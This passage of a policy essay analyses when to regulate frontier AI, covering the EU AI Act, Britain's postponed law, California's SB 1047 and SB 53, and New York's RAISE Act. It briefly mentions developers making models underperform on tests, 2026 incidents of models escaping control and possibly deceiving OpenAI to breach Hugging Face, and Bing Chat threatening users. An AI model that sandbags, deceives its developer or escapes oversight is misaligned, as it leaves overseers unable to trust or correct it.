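Legislators could avoid the problem by writing rules that work for any design, such as reporting duties, whistleblower protections and outside testing. Leicht supports these rules but thinks they are too small for the biggest questions, and is less keen on conditional laws like the ones Skladany proposes. If the trigger is vague, nobody knows when the law will start. If it is exact, developers can game it, for example by making a model do badly on the test that would bring it under the law. Politicians also get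 little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. But Leicht welcomed the US Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, because governments might need to act at any point.

The history of the 2021 draft strongly supports Leicht's first point. The Omnibus supports the related complaint that neither companies nor regulators knew what compliance required, since the legislators more or less said so. The 2026 incidents show a further problem that Leicht did not mention, because AI did damage before it reached the market, when a product law is weakest.

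The point about compute is less convincing. A threshold of 10^25 may well miss a small model that reasons for a long time, but the Act still covers the leading developers. The code of practice looks like a patch only if the Act was supposed to contain the details. The Act's drafters could answer that they put the details in a code because experts can revise a code more easily than legislators can revise a statute.

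Technical change also seems unlikely to have been the main trouble. Europe postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which it had spent longest preparing, but the rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added late and in a hurry, started on time. The likely reason is that the high-risk duties need standards for many industries and working authorities in 27 countries, whereas a few dozen companies build the largest models and one office in Brussels supervises them. So we can learn at least as much from the delay about how much administration a law requires as about how quickly AI changes.

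### What defenders can point to

Defenders of the Act stress that legislators corrected it before it passed, and that Europe therefore had an enforcement body when it needed one. In September 2026, as the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, a Commission spokesperson said that the Union already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can get access to models, evaluate them independently and ultimately restrict or recall them.

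The dates support this reading. The European Commission's powers began within weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure, and nobody had to draft an emergency law. The Commission could also call on a panel of experts it had already recruited, which met on 9 October to discuss models escaping control. Some of this was luck, because legislators had fixed the August date two years earlier without knowing what would happen that summer. But institutions that take years to build can help in an emergency only if work on them starts early, as it did here.

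It is less clear what the powers have achieved. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or restriction over the incidents, though it had acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape, in May. Benifei thinks the AI Office still needs more money, expertise and political support. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says the powers are also weak because a developer facing a restriction can say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. Europe had the powers ready for the summer's incidents, but they will not apply if the incidents turn out to fall under the research exemption.

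The duty concerning biological weapons has had a less eventful history. It also depends on a technical definition, since it applies only to models with systemic risk, but the harm it describes did not change when developers moved to models that reason for longer. The new ban on sexual images made without consent also addresses a harm legislators could see, and they added it in the same amendment that postponed the rules they could not yet make work. This gives some support to the view that early rules last better when they concern a known danger. The support is weak because the investigations reported so far are about hacking, and nobody has yet seen the Commission enforce the biological part against an unwilling company.

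### Britain's postponed law

Unlike the EU, Britain waited to legislate. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and the new government repeated the plan that July in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws planned for each session. Ministers then put the bill off, reportedly in part to stay in step with the Trump administration.

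In September 2026 a government spokesperson said "we should not assume" that existing law would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A month later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed a national AI law, telling the BBC that it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

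Britain has avoided Europe's missed deadlines and costly preparation, but it also lacks most of Europe's powers. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including no statutory right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system.

Reynolds's reason for waiting is that a country with a modest share of the market may fear that developers will leave it out. This has little to do with option value, because understanding the technology better would not remove that fear.

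## 2024: the fight over California's SB 1047

California had less reason than Britain to fear that AI developers would leave it out, because it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). The bill he vetoed would have made California the first American state to impose safety duties on developers of frontier models. Much of the debate was about whether anyone knew enough in 2024 to write such rules, and whether there would still be time to write them later.

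### Two versions of the bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the full bill in February 2024 as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Before training a covered model, a company had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. If so, it had to certify this "positive safety determination" under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it could train the model only with protection against theft, a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and it had to call off the training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

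A coalition of industry associations called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model before training it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), answered that a company only had to find out whether it could make the determination. Most companies probably could not, and would go ahead with training under the safeguards. That was a fair reading of the text, but it meant the determination served little purpose before training.

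Both houses passed a much-amended version in late August. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) dropped the determination and relied instead on a duty to take reasonable care.

| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million, plus expensive modifications of such models |
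| Main duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or work under safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Shutdown | The model and all copies and derivatives, with no clear exception for copies in other hands | Only what the developer controls |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2026 |
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models |

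The bill addressed very large harms. Its $500 million threshold applied to damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to damage from a model that acted with little supervision in ways that would be criminal for a person. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the test was instead mass casualties, with no dollar amount.

The bill's final version did not count harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. In effect, this set the baseline for measuring uplift. A developer could argue that a textbook or search engine gave the same help, but could not make that argument about a rival's frontier model. This avoided the problem with assessing marginal risk, in which each release looks acceptable compared with the one before.

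If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million line, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Courts could also award damages and order a company to stop. These fines are far smaller than the cost of a pandemic. For biological weapons, the more important provision was probably a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such a harm.

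The Board of Frontier Models would have included an expert on these weapons. Another state agency would have issued regulations updating the computing threshold every year, starting by January 2027, subject to the board's approval. This would have made the threshold easy to correct, but the agency could not have lowered the $100 million floor, so a cheaper model would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was.

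### Where the threshold came from

The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of large models report their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. Until federal testing guidance came out, the reports also had to include the results of any tests a company had run on whether its model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

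Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, probably because a small model can become very good at biology if it learns from little else. SB 1047 adopted the general threshold but not the biological one. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, 10^23 would cost about $100,000, so a specialised biological model could have fallen far below both of the bill's limits. There was a case for leaving such models out, because Biden's order required only reports, while SB 1047 would have required audits and shutdown plans that a university laboratory might struggle to afford.

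Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest existing models had probably been trained with about 10^25 operations. He said tests suggested that these models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs, so it was prudent to start testing at the next order of magnitude. At the pace at which training compute was growing, the largest models would reach that level in about a year and a half. The threshold therefore meant that the duties would begin when the next generation of models arrived. The industry coalition objected that any such number would be obsolete within a year, and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones.

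The order was easy to undo. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. Path dependency is much less of a worry when a new president can cancel the rules with a signature.

### Ball's three beliefs

Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 as premature in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wanted to wait for clearer evidence that models could cause a catastrophe, and said he would not necessarily be shocked if it came soon. He thought a later law could be based on that evidence and address the most likely dangers. The evidence would also push the federal government to act, which Ball thought better suited to the job than California. He also disliked the precedent of regulating a new technology on almost entirely speculative risks, because he expected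 many more new technologies in the coming decade.

Supporters of the bill replied that waiting for evidence would mean acting too late. According to Ball, this makes sense only for someone who holds three beliefs together:

1. Models will leap from doing hardly any harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled.
3. Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

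Ball found the leap the most believable of the three. Once a model can help with cyberattacks at all, the damage depends more on the value of the target than on the attacker's skill. He thought something similar might be true of biology. He considered biological risk "at least a bit overrated", because making a weapon takes equipment and many physical steps, but he granted that a model could surely give "some motivated group meaningful uplift".

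He was more doubtful that dangerous models would be uncontrolled, and went through four ways it could happen:

- **Open from the start.** A developer might publish the weights of a new frontier model. Ball thought this would take billions of dollars and a fanatical commitment to open release.
- **Badly guarded.** A company that keeps its weights private might control the model poorly. But it can watch what its customers do, and people who try to get around safeguards leave a pattern that it can detect.
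- **Open soon afterwards.** Companies such as Meta and Mistral might match a closed model that had already proved dangerous, and publish the weights anyway. Ball doubted that firms with investors and public attention would do this, though he allowed that an open model might have a dangerous ability that no closed model had shown.
- **Built by an enemy.** A hostile state or group might train its own model. This would take great resources, and such an enemy would hardly worry about a lawsuit from California's attorney general.

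On the third belief, Ball pointed to the pandemic, when the federal government took sweeping control of daily life within weeks. He thought it could seize every leading AI laboratory under the Defense Production Act if it felt threatened. SB 1047 showed that legislators were already eager to act without proof of danger, he argued, so he would be shocked if frightening new AI abilities did not change the politics. Ball concluded that policymakers would probably still have time to act if the bill were rejected.

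### Slow without being indifferent

Ball defined the third belief too strictly. A government acts too late if putting a rule into force takes longer than the time between convincing evidence and the harm. Indifference can cause that delay, but so can lobbying, a lawsuit, a veto or an argument about what the evidence means, even when the government cares a great deal.

SB 1047 shows how long regulation can take even when a legislature is willing. Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and it passed in under seven months. But the yearly audits and the penalties for harmful violations would have started only in January 2026, 23 months after the bill was introduced, and the first regulations were due almost a year after that. Important parts of the law would therefore have come after Ball's 18 months were over.

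Ball could fairly answer that legislators chose relaxed dates because they saw no emergency, and that they would move faster if they did. The pandemic supports him on speed, but governments imposed those controls when people were already dying. A rule meant to prevent an artificial epidemic has to come after a worrying test result and before the first death, and test results rarely frighten the public as much as full hospitals do. Ball conceded that the American government handles slow-moving problems, such as the federal debt, badly. Seizing the laboratories would also do nothing about weights that people had already downloaded.

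Regulation can come too late even without a leap in ability. A leap shortens the warning, but lawmakers can waste the longer warning that comes with gradual progress if the tests are poor or experts dispute them. Each new model then looks only slightly more dangerous than the last, and no single result convinces anybody.

Some version of the second belief is harder to do without, since a dangerous model does little damage while its owner prevents misuse. But Ball's list does not mention that someone might steal the weights of a closed model, which monitoring customers would not prevent. SB 1047 required developers to protect against theft and to report it within 72 hours. The open-weight cases also do not depend on fanatics, because a company may publish a model before anyone knows what it can do. Open models now follow closed ones so closely that the time before one matched a newly dangerous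 closed model could easily be at the short end of Ball's range.

Treating the three beliefs as independent can also understate the chance that all three are true. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a leap is 50 percent, the chance of uncontrolled models is 40 percent, and the chance of a late government is 20 percent. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 4 percent. But a leap leaves less time to respond, which makes a late government more likely. If the chance of a late government is 60 percent when the other two happen, the chance of all three is 12 percent.

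In the earlier worked example, q was the chance that harm comes before a government acts. For a rule with only a 40 percent chance of fitting the danger, waiting is better whether q is 4 or 12 percent. For a rule with a 90 percent chance of fitting and an even chance of later repair, acting early becomes better at about 9 percent, so waiting is better at 4 percent and acting early is better at 12. Even if Ball was somewhat too confident that governments would have time, he could still be right about SB 1047 if the bill was unlikely to fit the danger. He thought it was unlikely to, and described lawmakers as "stabbing in the dark", while Wiener thought they understood the danger fairly well.

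### The replies from Wiener and the scientists

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made a similar argument to Ball's. In a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she complained of "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science". The bill would have required companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist and to rule out dangers that nobody had a standard way to measure. Lofgren also noted that a federal agency had just advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now.

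In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied that anyone who waits for completely clear standards will never legislate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had recently published a detailed draft on handling the risks of powerful general-purpose models. The bill referred to the agency's standards and to industry practice, so its requirements could change as these improved. It required no licence or government approval. Wiener also doubted that Congress would step in, writing that it had passed no major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks, apart from a law against TikTok.

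This only partly answers Lofgren. A duty of reasonable care can start before the standards are settled, but a company then has to guess which tests a court will accept. Wiener's remark about Congress does point to a weakness in Ball's case, which depended on Washington doing better than it had in the past. Washington's response in 2026 would test that more directly.

Wiener presented biological weapons as a current concern. He quoted an expert who had tested one model and found that such tools had gone from useless to quite good within a year. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected that AI models would soon be able to create new pathogens. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of uplift. Lofgren therefore had some reason to say there was little scientific evidence, but she was wrong to treat the danger as unrelated to anything researchers could test.

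Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but believed that some catastrophic ones could emerge "within years, rather than decades". They wrote that rejecting the bill would be a historic mistake, and that this would become more evident within a year, when the next generation of models came out. No catastrophe happened in that year, but several large developers took precautions against biological misuse in 2025, which was roughly the kind of warning the professors had in mind.

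Yoshua Bengio, one of the four and among the most cited researchers in AI, made the argument about irreversibility separately in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse images. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could recall the model. Bengio argued that for far more capable models, the law has to apply before release. This is a good reason to test open-weight models in advance, whether or not AI abilities increase suddenly. It is a weaker reason to require the same duties for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw.

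AI companies were divided over the bill. OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. Even after the amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work.

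Supporters had another possible answer to Ball that did not depend on how soon the danger would come. Ball wanted evidence before regulation, and SB 1047 would have produced some by requiring developers to test for catastrophic abilities and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Ball relied on companies to keep doing this voluntarily. But someone could accept the point about evidence and still reject most of the bill, because a law can require disclosure without banning releases or imposing new liability. Ball more or less took this position a year later, when he supported SB 53.

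### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly over timing. He described AI as a technology "still in its infancy", said that adaptability was critical, and objected that no "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their abilities had informed the bill. He preferred to build on work already under way, such as the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing.

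But Newsom's position differed from Ball's. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and said the state might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. Ball wanted a clearer demonstration of danger before any such law, while Newsom asked for a study of where the technology was heading. That sounds like a lower bar, but Newsom did not explain what the study should contain or how long it should take. He also did not mention that SB 1047 provided for yearly updates to its computing threshold and guidance, which were at least an attempt at the adaptability he wanted.

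His other reasons were about scope and would have applied at any date. The bill selected models by cost and computation instead of by risk. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". It also applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

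The point about small models is a good one, especially for biology, but it supports writing the law differently rather than delaying it. Biden's order had already set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, which is one way to deal with the problem. The point about high-risk settings resembles the approach of Europe's 2021 draft, and works better for hiring or credit than for weapons. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home. The danger then comes from what the model can explain, and a law based only on where companies deploy their systems would miss it.

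Senator Scott Wiener replied angrily in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis. The first complaint is not quite fair, since a threshold can both cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, as the industry coalition had said in April. Wiener also wished the governor's office had raised its objections while the bill could still be amended.

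The veto left developers of the most powerful models with no binding safety restrictions from American lawmakers. Newsom announced that a group of experts would help California design "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the group on new legislation the following year.

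## 2025: what counts as evidence, and the turn to disclosure laws

Newsom's experts published their final report in June 2025, nine months after the veto. By then the debate over when to regulate had become largely about evidence. Almost everyone wanted AI policy to be based on evidence, but they disagreed about what a legislature should do while it had too little.

### The demand for proof

Lofgren and Newsom had both faulted SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis. In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, made the point more carefully in the article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that lawmakers should pursue "highly committal" policy only if the evidence for the risks behind it meets a high standard.

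Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because the companies that might face regulation hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have reasons not to create evidence, since lawyers commonly warn them that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may end up in front of a jury.

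A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the tenth ended in disaster. Industries have also asked for more evidence as a way of delaying rules. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

Casper and colleagues chose dangers that turned out to be real, so these cases show that people can abuse the demand for proof, but not that the demand is usually wrong. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen researchers had not disclosed their ties to technology companies, which is a reason to read the 2024 article warily but does not refute it.

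More usefully, they separate rules about what developers may do with their systems (substantive regulation) from rules about how developers work, such as keeping records and reporting accidents (process regulation). They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing facts. They list fifteen process rules, including registering large models, assessing risks and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of these fully in place, while Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute for studying AI.

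The two camps were closer than they sounded, since they agreed about what to do first. In July 2025 the same seventeen researchers, now joined by the other two leaders of Newsom's group, argued that governments should act while they wait for evidence. They wanted companies to test models before release and publish more about their safety practices. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test whether its safeguards work. This time they listed their industry positions. Neither camp said how much evidence would justify blocking a release.

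### The California report

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, applied this approach to the state. National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) summarises the report as "trust but verify", with transparency, reporting of harmful incidents, and legal thresholds that adapt as the technology changes. According to CDO Magazine, the report also warned that inaction could lock in unsafe norms. This makes path dependency an argument against delay as well, because a company's habits can become as hard to change as a statute.

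Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence that models contribute to weapons risks from novices had grown in the three months since their draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes this passage and adds that several companies had revised their own assessments of biological risk that year. American law did not require them to disclose this, so part of the evidence for the bioweapon objection was public only because some companies chose to publish it. A company under more commercial pressure might not do so.

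### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen researchers, had made a more sceptical argument with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they called estimating the probability of AGI risk "not meaningful", because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. There is also no accepted theory from which to calculate it. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should avoid committing to policies based on such guesses.

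They are right that a forecast of, say, 10 percent for human extinction deserves little trust. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgement about the risk, even if it is unstated. The best reply is that some policies make sense across a wide range of probabilities, so governments can choose them without knowing the exact probability.

In the earlier worked example, a fitting rule that arrived in time saved 90 after its own costs. Suppose a disclosure law costs 0.2 and its warnings lower the chance that the harm comes before the rule by five percentage points. If the danger is real, the law is worth 90 × 0.05 = 4.5. Anyone who thinks the chance that the danger is real is above 0.2 ÷ 4.5, or about 4 percent, therefore has reason to pass it. Two people who put that chance at 10 percent and 60 percent can support the same law without settling which of them is right.

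Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* similarly argues that people disagree about whether and when models could cause a catastrophe, and that disclosure could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether they need to regulate further.

The calculation depends on the burden of disclosure staying small. If there is a one-in-ten chance that legislators later expand the law into a bad rule with a burden of 20, the expected burden rises from 0.2 to 2.2. The law is then worth passing only for someone who thinks the danger is at least 49 percent likely to be real. Much of the disagreement about disclosure laws is about how likely this expansion is.

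Casper and colleagues answer that if disclosure leads to tougher rules, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. This is only partly convincing, because interest groups can also expand a law. Ball told 80,000 Hours that teachers' unions and other groups whose jobs AI threatens would try to take over any regulator set up for catastrophic risks. A disclosure law that creates no new regulator gives them less to take over.

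### What SB 53 requires

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and rewrote it to follow the experts' recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". The new bill dropped SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that the experts had hardly discussed liability. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

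California's SB 53 regulates companies in two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies are in the upper tier. The duties below come from the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

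| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results by the time of release | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
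| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Give those staff an anonymous way to report inside the company | No | Yes |
| Pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biological weapon risk counts only if the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing the weapon. As in SB 1047, information that people can get elsewhere does not count, unless the other source is also an AI model.

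The new whistleblower rules strongly protect the employees they cover. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the rules cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

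The penalties are small. A company with $500 million in revenue would lose at most 0.2 percent of that revenue for each violation. The law also penalizes companies for breaking frameworks they write themselves, so a company can lower its risk of penalties by promising less. Companies have some reason to promise more, because courts may compare their published policies when deciding what counts as reasonable care. Transformer mentions this as an indirect way for disclosure to strengthen later lawsuits.

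Nobody routinely checks what the companies publish, so verification now depends mostly on employees willing to speak up. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections and verification. Legislators had planned to require outside audits from 2030 but removed the requirement shortly before the final votes. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

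Two other late changes matter more for biological weapons. The August 2025 version of the bill, as Ball summarised it in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, would have required developers to report any theft of a closed model's weights and the first time a model crossed one of their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. The final law has no separate duty to report a crossed threshold, though large developers must still publish the results of risk assessments when they release a model. Developers have to report a theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so if a group stole a model to help it make a pathogen, the company could stay silent until the weapon had hurt somebody. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

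SB 53 allows for some later corrections. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department has to recommend whether to change the definitions of who and what the law covers. The legislature would still have to pass any change. The state can also let companies report incidents under an equivalent federal scheme, which would reduce duplication if Congress creates one.

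### New York's version and the first year

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill went further than SB 53 because it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that turned it into a disclosure law much like California's, and The New Republic describes it as a replica.

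The two laws differ somewhat. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days, and its fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Some people will welcome the expertise this office could build, but Ball's worry about interest groups taking over a regulator applies more to the office than to anything in SB 53. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any information.

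California's law has been in force since the start of 2026, but the state has told the public little about what it has uncovered. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. Secrecy is reasonable for a report that explains how a model helped with a weapon, but the secrecy has so far made it hard to judge whether disclosure produces the evidence its supporters promised.

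Anyone can read the companies' own publications, and legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law may therefore have done more to keep companies from stopping than to increase what people could read. That is still useful, because companies are most likely to stop publishing when the results are bad.

The attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows how much an incident law depends on its definitions. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or injury, and none was reported. The attack could still count if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but a company could dispute each part of that test. It is a serious weakness in a law meant to give early warning that a frontier model can break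 into another firm's systems without its developer clearly having to report it to California.

### Why Ball backed SB 53

Ball's support for SB 53 surprised people who remembered an early essay on SB 1047 in which he accused California of trying to "strangle AI". He explained to 80,000 Hours that amendments had improved SB 1047 enough by the end of the 2024 session that he thought there was a plausible case for it. But he still disliked its compute threshold, found its liability provisions premature, and was less sure than its supporters about the exact nature of the catastrophic risks.

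In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. After using it a little, Ball concluded that progress would be fast and that superhuman coding or mathematics was near. He also came to understand the people behind SB 1047 better.

Models have improved greatly at coding and mathematics since then, as Ball expected. It is less clear that o1 should have changed his mind about biological weapons, since skill at mathematics does not show that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. o1 made powerful AI look nearer, which left less time to write rules, but it did not show which dangers powerful AI would bring.

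The change in the bill probably mattered more than the change in Ball's expectations. Soon after the veto he told Lawfare that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general". In October 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed four measures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Companies would tell the public when a model first showed a major new ability, publish the goals they train their models to pursue, explain why they believe those models are safe, and protect whistleblowers. Although the two men still disagreed about SB 1047, they argued that under deep uncertainty transparency has less downside than other rules, and that the public cannot sensibly decide whether to regulate a technology without knowing what companies are building.

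SB 53 falls short of what Ball had proposed, because a company can develop a dangerous AI ability in private and tell only the state, in a confidential summary that may come months later. He supported the bill anyway, and in August 2025 he praised its drafters for leaving technical methods to the developers and for aiming mainly at large companies, though he still expected the compute threshold to become outdated.

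Ball's reservations were mostly about the future. He worried that the law would keep later policy focused on weapons and cyberattacks, which were not the main ways AI was then harming people, and that later legislatures would gradually turn disclosure duties into detailed commands. He also thought the definition of an incident was too broad, and suggested counting a model's deception of its developer only where it posed a material risk. The final text contains such a condition. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now works for a company that SB 53 regulates. He formed the views described here before he joined.

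Ball's case also helps show how much warning a government needs. He changed his view within weeks of trying o1, but California's disclosure law took effect more than fifteen months after the model appeared, even though it had a willing sponsor and much less opposition than SB 1047. That is close to the upper end of the 6 to 18 months he had thought policymakers would have, and the law does not restrict what developers may release.

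### The moratorium and the Action Plan

While California was drafting SB 53, Republicans in Congress were pushing for a moratorium on state AI regulation. Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* describes a ten-year version. Supporters feared that companies would face fifty conflicting sets of rules. The fear had some basis, but Ball wrote that only several dozen of the more than 1,000 state AI bills introduced in 2025 would really regulate anything.

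The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, remained under debate, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The path dependency argument against early rules also counts against a ten-year moratorium on state rules. Legislators would be writing the ban before they knew what the technology would look like, and companies would build their plans around it. Ball thought general superintelligence might arrive in five to ten years, or a little later, so the moratorium could have lasted until after it arrived. A shorter moratorium, or one paired with federal disclosure duties, would have been easier to defend on those grounds.

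Three weeks after the vote, the White House published the AI Action Plan, whose main staff writer was Ball. Its first item promised to free the industry from "bureaucratic red tape". But the plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the administration's new name for the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones. Its biosecurity section proposed making federal research funding conditional on using DNA suppliers that screen synthesis orders.

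Ball explained to 80,000 Hours why he made an exception for such measures. He generally wants government to react to problems instead of predicting them, but thinks it should prepare early when a threat is well defined. His clearest example is replacing today's encryption before quantum computers can break it. He put biosecurity in the same category, though he said it allowed a broader range of responses.

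The Action Plan was an executive policy, so a later president could abandon it as easily as Trump had revoked Biden's order. It also did not require companies to let the government test their models before release. Federal evaluators could test a model's ability to help with biological weapons only if the model was already public or its developer chose to share it.

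## Late 2025: the case for waiting, made by someone who expects superintelligence

On 24 September 2025, five days before Newsom signed SB 53, Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House, recorded a three-hour interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which published it on 10 December. Its section on timing, "The case for regulating at the last possible moment", is probably the fullest argument for delay by anyone who expects superintelligence soon. In his 2024 essay on SB 1047, Ball had mostly argued that governments would still have time to act. In the interview, he said more about what governments can know in advance and the damage a mistaken law might do.

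### What Ball expects to happen

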